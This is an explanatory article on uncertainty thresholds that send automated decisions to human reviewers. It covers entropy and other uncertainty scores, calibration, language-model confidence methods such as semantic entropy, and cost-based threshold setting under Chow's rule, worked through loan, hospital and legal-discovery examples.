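# Uncertainty thresholds for human review of automated decisions

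## How an uncertain case reaches a person

An uncertainty threshold for human review is a limit on how unsure an automated system may be about a case and still decide it on its own. If the system's uncertainty exceeds the limit, a person decides. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were designing machines to read cheques. Developers now apply it to credit models, medical classifiers, language models and AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision).

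Researchers mostly write about this subject under the names "reject option" and "selective prediction". They use "reject" to mean withholding a decision on a case, which can cause confusion in lending, where a "rejected" case may well end in a loan. "Escalation" is a plainer word for the automated system passing a case to a person, who then decides it.

### One loan application

In an invented example, a self-employed electrician applies to a lender for a £12,000 loan. The lender has trained a model on past loans and whether customers repaid them. From the application form and credit file, the model computes an 85% probability that the electrician will repay and a 15% probability of default. Repayment is more likely, so the system proposes to approve the loan. Its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, is 85%.

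Software then turns the two probabilities into an uncertainty score. This lender uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the possible answers. With two answers, entropy runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (even odds), and a split of 85 to 15 comes to 0.61 bits.

The system then compares the case's entropy with a threshold. The lender's trigger, the rule that causes escalation, is "entropy above 0.4 bits", so the threshold is 0.4. With two possible answers, 0.4 bits corresponds to a confidence of about 92%. The system therefore decides alone when the probability of repayment is above 92% or below 8%, and escalates everything in between. How far a case is beyond either limit makes no difference. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with limits at 0.2 and 0.8, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead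 to the same decision. The electrician's 85% is between 8% and 92%, so the file goes to an underwriter.

The underwriter asks for the applicant's current contracts, which the model never had, and finds that the client who provides half the applicant's income is leaving in the spring. The underwriter declines the loan. Because the system had proposed approval, this is an override, a person's reversal of the decision the system proposed or made. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* describes two types of override that lenders distinguish. A high-side override treats the applicant less favourably than the algorithm did, and a low-side override treats the applicant more favourably. If the underwriter had approved the loan, there would have been an escalation but no override.

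Last, the lender files a record of the probabilities, the entropy, the threshold in force that day, the proposed decision, and the underwriter's decision and reason. For mortgages that the US government insures, archived guidance from HUD, the federal housing department, required lenders to put the automated system's complete findings report in the case file, and held the lender accountable whatever the system's assessment. The lender can also use the record to check later whether the overrides were good decisions. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an American bank supervisor's manual with text from 2007, tells examiners to expect bank managers to review how overrides perform.

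The toy lender approves anyone who is more likely to repay than default. Real lenders don't, because a bad loan usually loses far more than a good one earns. According to the FDIC, a bank picks a cut-off score by weighing approvals against losses, and some banks give additional judgmental review to scores in a band around it. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, describe the same arrangement as two cut-offs on a probability, with a "review" outcome between "good" and "bad". This band moves with the lender's cut-off, while an entropy band is always centred on even odds. If a lender refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, the close decisions are about applicants near 10%. An applicant at 50% is easy to refuse, even though it is highly uncertain whether they would repay.

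### Why a high score is not a fault

Suppose 100 past applicants had files just like the electrician's, and 85 of them repaid. If nothing in the files distinguishes those 85 from the other 15, then 85% is the correct estimate of the electrician's chance of repaying, and 0.61 bits accurately measures the uncertainty that remains given the file. A model that put the chance at 99% would be overconfident.

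Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this situation ambiguity in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. More training data does not resolve it when the inputs do not determine the outcome. They add that one can read such a case as a sign of missing inputs. On that reading, the purpose of the review is to find the missing information. The underwriter helped by fetching a fact, and rereading the same file would have left the odds at 85 to 15.

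Ambiguity can also come from a model too simple for the pattern it has to learn, such as one that draws a straight line between two groups whose true border is curved. Hendrickx and colleagues treat novelty separately. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke, the population drifted or somebody designed the input to mislead the model. Entropy is less reliable for detecting novelty, since a model can extrapolate badly and still give one outcome a high probability. Designers typically catch novel cases with a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model predicts.

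*CHASE* (2026) notes that a single confidence score does not show whether the doubt comes from ordinary prediction error, a mismatch with the training data or insufficient evidence. A reviewer who receives only "0.61 bits" therefore cannot tell which problem is present. Each has a different remedy, so the reviewer loses time working out which one applies.

### The vocabulary, with numbers

Say the lender receives 1,000 applications in a month.

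| Term | Meaning | This month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation | The system passes a case to a person, who decides it | The electrician's file |
| Escalation rate | Share of cases the system sends to a person | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Coverage | Share of cases the system decides without a person | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among the cases the system decides without a person | 24 of 800, or 3% |
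| Override | A person reverses the decision the system proposed or made | 40 of the 200 escalated cases |
| Calibration | Match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Of 100 answers with 90% confidence, 90 are right |

Coverage and selective risk should be read together, because a lender that automated only its ten easiest files would have a selective risk near zero but almost no automation. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) states the aim as minimizing risk at sufficient coverage or, equivalently, maximizing coverage at a target risk. It defines risk as the average loss over the accepted cases. This is a little more general than an error rate, since a lender can count a defaulted loan as worse than a good customer turned away.

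Selective risk doesn't measure how well people decide the escalated cases. If the model had also decided the 200 escalated cases and got 50 wrong, the month's total would be 74 errors in 1,000 decisions. If the underwriters get 30 wrong, the total is 54. If they also get 50 wrong, the lender has paid for 200 reviews without reducing the number of errors, and selective risk is still 3%.

Lenders also cannot observe all of their errors. Suppose the 24 automatic mistakes are 23 approved loans that defaulted and one refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. The lender will see the 23 defaults but will never learn that the refusal was a mistake, because it made no loan. Lending to refused applicants to find out how they would behave would cost too much. The FDIC describes the usual workaround, "reject inferencing", in which modellers assume how those applicants would have behaved. A measured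 selective risk in credit is therefore partly an estimate.

The threshold is reliable only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Most credit scores only rank people, as the FDIC notes, and a lender has to use its own history to convert them into default rates, because the same score carries different odds at different banks. If an overconfident model had given the electrician 95% when the true figure was 85%, the entropy would have been 0.29 bits, below the threshold, instead of 0.61, and the loan would have been approved without human review. If it then defaulted, that would be a confident error, meaning a wrong decision whose measured uncertainty was too low to trigger a review.

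### Three jobs for the person

People use "human oversight" to mean three different jobs. In one, a person approves every action before it takes effect. If each file took twenty minutes, reviewing the lender's 1,000 monthly applications would take about 333 hours, and automation would save little work other than typing.

In another arrangement, an uncertainty threshold sends the person only the uncertain cases. The same lender then needs about 67 hours of review. The main attraction is the time saved, but the other 800 decisions take effect without a person seeing them.

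The remaining job is to watch the system run and stop it if something goes wrong. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, describes this as the usual set-up for AI agents in office work. Nothing directs the person's attention to a particular case, so they have to notice problems themselves. Older evidence suggests that this is difficult. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

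The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for "critical or ambiguous decisions". Only 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous.

### What else can set off a review

"Critical or ambiguous" combines an uncertainty trigger, which sends a case to a person when the system's confidence is low, with a stakes trigger, which does so when a mistake would have serious consequences, whatever the confidence. Under a stakes trigger, the lender might send every loan above £50,000 to a person, including those with 99% confidence. A trigger on forbidden actions applies whatever the confidence or loan size. The lender might bar the system from changing the bank account that receives the money, and send every attempt to a person.

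Random sampling picks cases regardless of what is in them, so it can reach the ordinary-looking confident errors that the other triggers miss. But it finds errors slowly. If the lender rechecks 2% of its 800 automatic decisions, it looks at 16 files a month. With a selective risk of 3%, it would find no errors in about six months out of ten, and about six errors in a full year.

Real systems combine triggers for human review. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, which evaluates applications for federally insured mortgages, returns "Accept" or "Refer", and a human underwriter must review every "Refer". The scorecard sorts by credit risk, not measured uncertainty, so applicants who are clearly bad risks also go to a person. Written rules also require a manual downgrade from "Accept" to "Refer" in particular circumstances. Some credit card lenders use something closer to an uncertainty trigger, which the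 FDIC calls a dual-scoring matrix. Two separate scores each have a cut-off, and an applicant who passes one and fails the other falls into a gray area. The disagreement marks the case as doubtful even when neither score looks doubtful alone.

### Where the idea came from

C. K. Chow worked out the theory of when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one as too uncertain. A 1957 paper by Chow, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), considered magnetic-ink numerals on business documents, some of which were ambiguous because of worn print and electrical noise. Chow's design had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and it weighted mistakes by their harm, since reading a four as a nine may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow sent rejected characters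 to a rescan or to manual inspection and proved how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more under what is now called Chow's rule. Chow also noted that every rejection rule throws out some characters that the machine would have read correctly.

Chow's theory assigns a penalty to each rejection but doesn't cover how reviewing the rejected cases affects people. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined that effect in 1983, writing about process plants and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining cases are hard and abnormal and require more skill than average, but the operator no longer does the routine work that used to maintain that skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

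How far this applies to a loan desk depends on the escalation rate. Bainbridge's operators had seconds or minutes to respond, and she acknowledges that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers and that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice. An underwriter who reviews 200 escalated files a month also gets that practice, but sees only doubtful cases and has no ordinary files to compare them with. An underwriter who reviews two a month is much closer to the operators Bainbridge had in mind.

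### Four questions

Whether escalation does any good depends on four things, and a failure in any one of them can undo the other three.

- Does the score track error? If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over high and low entropy, the 200 escalated files are no more likely to be wrong than the 800 others.
- Is the threshold right? At 0.4 bits the lender reviews 200 files. A lower limit would catch more errors and cost more hours, and it would also send more sound decisions to review.
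- Does the person do better? The underwriter had the applicant's contracts. Many reviewers have only what the model had.
- Does the person really look? People tend to go along with a machine's proposal (automation bias), and a reviewer who approves nearly everything without examining it is a rubber stamp.

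## Entropy and other measures of a decision's uncertainty

The lender's trigger uses Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of information. If p stands for the probability of each possible answer, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The term −log₂ p measures how surprising an answer would be. An answer with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise if the model's probabilities are right. For the electrician, repayment would carry 0.23 bits and default 2.74 bits. Multiplying these by their probabilities, 85% and 15%, gives 0.20 and 0.41, which add up to an entropy of 0.61 bits.

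Some software uses natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats instead of bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). If an engineer entered the lender's 0.4-bit threshold as 0.4 in a program that works in nats, the system would start deciding without human review at 86% confidence instead of 92%.

### Two possible answers

Two other common scores are the top probability, which is the system's confidence, and the gap between the two highest probabilities.

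| Top probability | Gap | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

When a decision has only two possible answers, the top probability determines the other, so entropy, confidence and the gap between the two probabilities all rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. "Entropy above 0.4 bits", "confidence below 92%" and "gap below 0.84" send the same cases to review. The choice of score matters only because people like round numbers, and a round number on one scale can be an odd threshold on another. Entropy changes little near even odds, falling by 0.03 bits as confidence rises from 50% to 60%, compared with 0.47 bits from 90% to 100%.

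A benchmark on screening medical literature shows how this can mislead. Researchers writing a systematic review screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few relevant papers. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) trained a classifier to sort papers from eight drug reviews into "include" and "exclude", and compared several rules for flagging doubtful ones. They scored 6,932 papers three times each, for 20,796 observations. Flagging papers with a gap below 0.15 selected 14.5% of all papers, including 21.1% of the relevant ones. Flagging those with entropy above 0.9 bits selected 42.2%, including 53.1% of the relevant ones.

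The entropy rule was looser than the gap rule, but entropy is not a more sensitive measure here. A gap below 0.15 means a confidence below 57.5%, while entropy above 0.9 bits means a confidence below about 68%. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha report that every paper the gap rule flagged was also above the entropy threshold, which is inevitable with these thresholds when there are only two possible answers. The two rules are therefore different cutoffs on the same scale, and a review team can adjust the cutoff to suit the number of people it has.

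Neither rule did much better than chance. A random 42.2% of the papers would contain about 42.2% of the relevant ones, so the entropy rule did 1.26 times as well as random selection, and the stricter gap rule did 1.46 times as well. These figures are based on relevant papers, not on the classifier's mistakes, so a relevant paper that the classifier confidently and correctly included counts as one the trigger missed.

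### Three or more answers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to route referral letters to cardiology, neurology or surgery. If its probabilities are well calibrated, three letters might look like this:

| Letter | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Gap | Chance that the top answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.40 | 40% |
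| C | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 1.52 | 0.22 | 52% |

An entropy trigger at 1.2 bits would send letter B to a person and let the system route letter A, even though the system is more likely to get A wrong. Entropy rises when the probability left over from the top answer is spread over more answers, but that spread has no effect on whether the top answer is right. The gap ranks A as the most doubtful letter, although C is slightly more likely to go to the wrong department. If the probabilities are calibrated, one minus the top probability is the chance of error, so it ranks the letters correctly.

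The general rule, from *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), is that the score should match the loss the user cares about. Each of these scores, apart from the gap, is the model's expected loss under a particular penalty. Entropy corresponds to log loss, which is higher when the model gave the true answer a lower probability, and one minus the top probability corresponds to a count of errors. Hofman and colleagues prove that holding back the cases with the highest expected loss gives the best results over all possible thresholds. They also tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicted types of forest cover. The matching score did best for each loss, with the largest advantage when they counted errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, and the advantage shrinks if they aren't.

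Entropy is a slightly odd default for a system that picks one answer and is either right or wrong. It makes more sense if someone downstream uses all the probabilities. The threshold also has to change with the number of possible answers, because the maximum entropy is log₂ of that number: 1 bit for two answers, 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten. At 95% confidence, a system with two answers has an entropy of 0.29 bits, which is below the lender's threshold, but a system with ten answers can reach 0.44 bits, which is above it.

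*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes entropy as a measure of how close a distribution is to uniform. Entropy does not depend on what the answers are, so an even split between cardiology and neurology scores 1 bit, the same as an even split between "send home" and "operate tonight". It also does not measure whether the probabilities are right.

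### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model has not learned enough, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Separating the two takes more than one set of probabilities, such as those from several models.

Say the lender trains four models on its past loans, with different random starting points, and averages their predictions. A café owner applies. The lender has made hundreds of loans to similar cafés, half of which were repaid, and all four models predict a 50% chance of repayment. Then a drone surveyor applies, a kind of applicant the lender has rarely seen. Two models extrapolate to a 95% chance of repayment and two to 5%. The average is again 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit for both applicants.

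The total splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the models disagree. For the café owner, each model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, which accounts for the whole 1-bit total, so the mutual information is 0. For the surveyor, the total is also 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the mutual information is the other 0.71 bits.

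More data would help with the surveyor. After a few hundred loans to drone surveyors, the four models would converge, perhaps on 95%, or on 50% if surveyors turn out to be as unpredictable as cafés. Another thousand café loans would still leave the café owner at 50%. An underwriter who knows the surveying trade could also settle the surveyor's case today, but no underwriter, however experienced, can tell whether a particular café will have a bad summer.

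But the electrician's 15% chance of default was noise only given the information in the file, and looking at the contracts changed the decision. Ignorance, too, can require information from another source. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not noise does not shrink with any amount of further data of the kind the model will meet in use, but disappears after a single observation from another source. Whether a reviewer can reduce the uncertainty therefore depends on what the reviewer can find out, as well as on the kind of uncertainty.

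Hofman and colleagues argue for using total uncertainty to decide which cases the machine should withhold, since it is equally likely to be wrong about the café owner and the surveyor. For spotting unfamiliar inputs, mutual information did best in their tests. They trained image classifiers on one collection of photographs and then showed them pictures from others. When the unfamiliar pictures were of house numbers, mutual information from an ensemble of models was higher for the unfamiliar picture in 87% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture. A version that counts disagreement only when the models choose different top answers did so in 78%. However, their argument for total uncertainty does not account for what happens to a case after it is withheld. If a person then has to decide it, there is a reason to favour sending the surveyor's file for review, because a person is more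 likely to add something there.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes mutual information for measuring divergence between models more than ignorance. Four models trained on the same files can share a blind spot and make the same prediction about the surveyor, in which case mutual information is zero. The paper also points out that a 50–50 prediction can mean either that the odds are known to be even or that nothing is known at all.

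For most language models, uncertainty cannot be split into missing knowledge and noise. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a deployed language model is a single trained model, so the formula gives zero mutual information and counts missing knowledge as noise. They still consider the distinction important, because an agent should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and search or hand over the task when it lacks a fact.

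### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it can phrase the same answer in many ways.

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software can calculate the entropy of those probabilities. The software then has to reduce the entropies for an answer's tokens to one score. Averaging them can hide doubt about a single part of the answer. In "Your notice period ends on 14 March", for example, nearly all the doubt may be in the number. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take both images and text, found that the highest token entropy in an answer predicted errors better than the average.

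Another method scores an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 95%, a five-token answer scores 77% and a twenty-token answer scores 36%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this length bias as a weakness of token scores, along with their inability to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge.

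Token probabilities can also make a model look uncertain when it has settled on a meaning but splits its probability between wordings, such as "TV" and "television". In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings before scoring the answer. On six open models and three sets of questions, this method was always better than the plain probability of the answer at telling right answers from wrong ones.

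### Repeated samples

If the language model only has to choose a label, developers can run it several times on the same case, count the labels and take the entropy of the counts. This method doesn't require token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulates entropy-based review for lawsuits, where each side must hand over documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as advice from its lawyers. An agent built on GPT-4o classified each of 5,000 synthetic documents ten times, and an attorney took over when the entropy of the ten labels passed a threshold.

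| Threshold | Escalation rate | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No escalation | 0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Attorneys review everything | 100% | 0.4% |

Sending any documents to attorneys, even at random, would produce some of this improvement. If the system had sent a random 23.7% of them, and the attorneys had made mistakes at their usual rate of 0.4%, about 6.4% of privileged documents would still have been wrongly cleared. The simulation's rate was half that, at 3.2%, which suggests that the score identified the risky documents. The agent also had other safeguards, which Sinha and colleagues did not test separately, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the entropy trigger.

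They call their score a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is doubtful, because ten runs of one model will also disagree about a document that is truly borderline. Their score is closer to total entropy.

Ten samples also allow only a few entropy values. With two labels, a 10–0 count has an entropy of 0 bits, 9–1 has 0.47 and 8–2 has 0.72, with no values in between. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 bits would therefore escalate the same documents. The simulation's two thresholds escalated different sets, so it must have used more than two labels or another scale. The paper does not give the unit. Small samples can also miss uncertainty entirely. A label that the model produces one time in ten will be absent from about 35% of batches of ten.

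### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers works for labels but not for free text, where ten answers may have ten different wordings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this by grouping answers by meaning before counting them. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next.

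Suppose a customer asks the lender's chatbot whether there is a charge for repaying a loan early.

1. The software samples ten answers to the same question. Six of them, in six wordings, mean that there is no charge. Three give a charge of one month's interest, and one gives a charge of two months' interest.
2. A second language model groups the answers. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, given the question. "You can repay early for free" and "We don't charge for early repayment" pass. "There is a charge" and "The charge is one month's interest" would not, because the implication runs only one way.
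3. The software takes the entropy of the groups. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they contribute 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits, for a total of about 1.30 bits.

If the software had treated every wording as a separate answer, the entropy would have been 3.32 bits. It would have been the same if all ten answers had meant "no charge", but the semantic entropy would then have been zero.

This example uses group counts, the version for models whose users can see only the text output. The full version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

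Deciding which answers to group together takes judgement. In one example, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some sampled answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and reported high uncertainty, though the answers agreed. In a contract case, however, the exact day might be the point in dispute.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings and 50% for guessing. The models were from 2023 and wrote full sentences. Cao and colleagues had newer models write short answers and got a mixed result. Semantic entropy beat a simple token-probability score on a set of questions taken from Google searches (74–81% against 70–76%, depending on the model), but lost on trivia questions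 (82–84% against 86–89%). Short answers leave less variation in wording to strip out, but that can't fully explain the loss on trivia, because the answers to the Google questions were short too. Semantic entropy is also zero when a model repeats the same mistake every time, which Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, 2026) found to be common in one of their models.

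### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Results vary widely. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 for the others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration, and several did worse than a calibrated guesser. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a judgement about authorship. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. A developer can't assume that a good result on factual questions will hold for another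 task.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% on answers that were right about 82% of the time. With two possible answers, 98% confidence gives an entropy of 0.14 bits and 82% gives 0.68 bits, so the lender's 0.4-bit trigger would miss cases it should send for review. If the overconfidence is stable, a developer can correct it by relabelling 98% as 82%. Tied scores are harder to fix. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 80.7% of the readable responses had the maximum confidence, whether or not they were right, so a threshold can only escalate all of those answers or none of them.

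Software can avoid the round numbers by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability the model assigns to the token "True". In the same tests, this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for stated confidence. Cao and colleagues found that the score performed close to chance on some of their smaller models.

Having a model reconsider its own uncertain decisions does not seem to change them. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha also had a language model screen the papers, and gave it a second try, with the classifier's scores added, whenever its first response hedged or stated less than high confidence. The model got a second try on 22.2% of papers and never changed its decision. The experiment did not test whether a human reviewer would have changed any of those decisions.

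### What each score costs

The percentages are extra running times that Cao and colleagues measured, relative to the time the model takes to answer. The other entries follow from the number of runs.

| Score | Access needed | Extra computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.01–0.13% |
| Probabilities added up by meaning | Token probabilities and the model's internal word representations | 0.5–7% |
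| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | 7–40% |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Label entropy, ten samples | Text only | Ten runs instead of one |
| Semantic entropy, five extra samples | Text only, plus a model to compare meanings | 187–480% |
| Mutual information | Several trained models | One run per model, plus the training |

Nearly all the computation for semantic entropy goes into sampling, so ten extra samples would take roughly twice as much as five. Even ten would cost little compared with twenty minutes of an underwriter's time. Delay can matter more, for example when a customer is waiting in a chat window. The legal agent took 14 seconds per document with its model calls in parallel and around five minutes with them in sequence, although that includes twenty further runs for a separate check on its reasoning. For an agent that takes many steps,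 the sampling has to be repeated at each step, and a score for one step does not give the chance that the whole task succeeds.

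## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

The lender's threshold of 0.4 bits has so far been arbitrary. The lender can derive it from the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of a review.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and a review costs 5. The units don't matter, because only the ratio affects the result. If the model's confidence p is calibrated, its answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so letting the system act costs 100 × (1 − p) on average. Sending the case to a reviewer who is always right costs 5. The system should escalate when acting costs more:

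(1 − p) × error cost > review cost

which is the same as

p < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

With these costs, the threshold is 95% confidence, or 0.29 bits of entropy if there are two possible answers. At 90% confidence, acting costs 10 on average, so a review saves 5. At 98%, acting costs 2 on average, so a review wastes 3.

This is Chow's rule. It is optimal because the system has two options for each case and the rule always picks the one with the lower expected cost, so no other policy can have a lower expected total. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) also proves that the threshold is unique.

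Correct decisions can have a cost too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general ratio, which subtracts the cost of a correct decision from both the review cost and the error cost. If a correct automatic decision costs 1 to process, the ratio is 4/99 and the threshold rises to 96%. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, the rule never escalates a decision with two possible answers, because confidence never falls below 50%.

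Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 3% of cases wrong and each mistake costs 100, the expected cost of a review is 5 + 3 = 8. The threshold falls to 92%, or 0.40 bits, which is the lender's trigger. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the general rule: review when confidence is below 1 − reviewer error rate − (review cost / error cost). The machine should therefore decide more cases alone when reviewers are less accurate. If the underwriters got 10% of cases wrong, the threshold would be 85%, and the electrician's application would be exactly at the threshold. A single error rate is a simplification, since reviewers do better on some cases than on others, and the review cost of 5 should include any harm from delay as well as the reviewer's time.

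### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender 100, a wrong refusal costs 10 in lost profit, a review still costs 5, and the reviewer is always right. Let p now be the probability of repayment. Approving costs 100 × (1 − p) on average, and refusing costs 10 × p. Approval is cheaper than review when p is above 0.95, and refusal is cheaper than review when p is below 0.5. Applications with p in between should go to the underwriter.

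| Probability of repayment | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Saving from review | Entropy (bits) | Cheapest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | −4 | 0.47 | Refuse |
| 0.45 | 55 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.99 | Refuse |
| 0.80 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0.72 | Review |
| 0.91 | 9 | 9.1 | 4 | 0.44 | Review |
| 0.94 | 6 | 9.4 | 1 | 0.33 | Review |
| 0.97 | 3 | 9.7 | −2 | 0.19 | Approve |

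No entropy threshold can produce the last column. The system should refuse the applicant at 0.45 without a review despite nearly maximum entropy, while the applicant at 0.94 needs a review despite low entropy. A threshold low enough to escalate the applicant at 0.94 would escalate every applicant between 0.06 and 0.94, including those the lender should refuse without a review. A threshold high enough to exclude the applicant at 0.45 would escalate only applicants between 0.45 and 0.55.

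Review saves the most at about 0.91, where approving and refusing cost nearly the same. A lender with no reviewers would put its cut-off at the same point.

Entropy fails here because it matches log loss, not the lender's costs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action. For this lender, this expected loss is the smaller of 100 × (1 − p) and 10 × p.

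Chow's rule works with any kind of loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives a general form in which the system escalates when the expected loss reaches the cost of review. Under log loss, the expected loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from them. If the model's probabilities are right, that term is zero. "Entropy above 0.4 bits" is then exactly Chow's rule for someone who uses log loss and counts each review as a loss of 0.4 bits, whereas the lender's losses are in money.

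Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, work through a case with more unequal error costs. A classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C that day, which is warm enough to harm salmon. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 1% for a predicted safe day or 33% for a predicted warm day, so the two predictions need different confidence thresholds.

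Their formula for the cost of review also depends on which mistake the reviewer is likely to make. If the lender's underwriters get 3% of cases wrong, the lower limit of the review band rises from 0.50 to 0.63, while the upper limit stays close to 0.95. Nearly all applicants near 0.95 would repay, so most of the underwriters' mistakes there are wrong refusals, which cost little. Near the lower limit, more of their mistakes are wrong approvals, which cost more.

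### What miscalibration costs

Chow's rule assumes that the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. If the model overstates that chance by μ, the system escalates a decision only when the true chance is below the threshold minus μ. For example, a lender that sets its threshold at 95% and uses a model that is overconfident by 5 percentage points escalates only decisions whose true chance of being right is below 90%.

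DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If f(t) is the density of cases whose true chance of being right is t, raising the effective threshold t slightly changes the expected cost at the rate

f(t) × [review cost − (1 − t) × error cost]

The rate at which expected cost changes with the threshold t is negative below the best threshold and positive above it, so raising t saves money only until it reaches that point. The larger the bias, the further it moves the effective threshold from the best one.

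For example, take 1,000 automated decisions whose true chances of being right are spread evenly between 90% and 100%. An error costs 100, a review costs 5, and reviewers are always right.

| Bias | Effective threshold | Reviews | Expected errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 500 | 12.5 | 3,750 |
| Overconfident by 2.5 points | 92.5% | 250 | 28 | 4,063 |
| Overconfident by 5 points | 90% | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
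| Underconfident by 5 points | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

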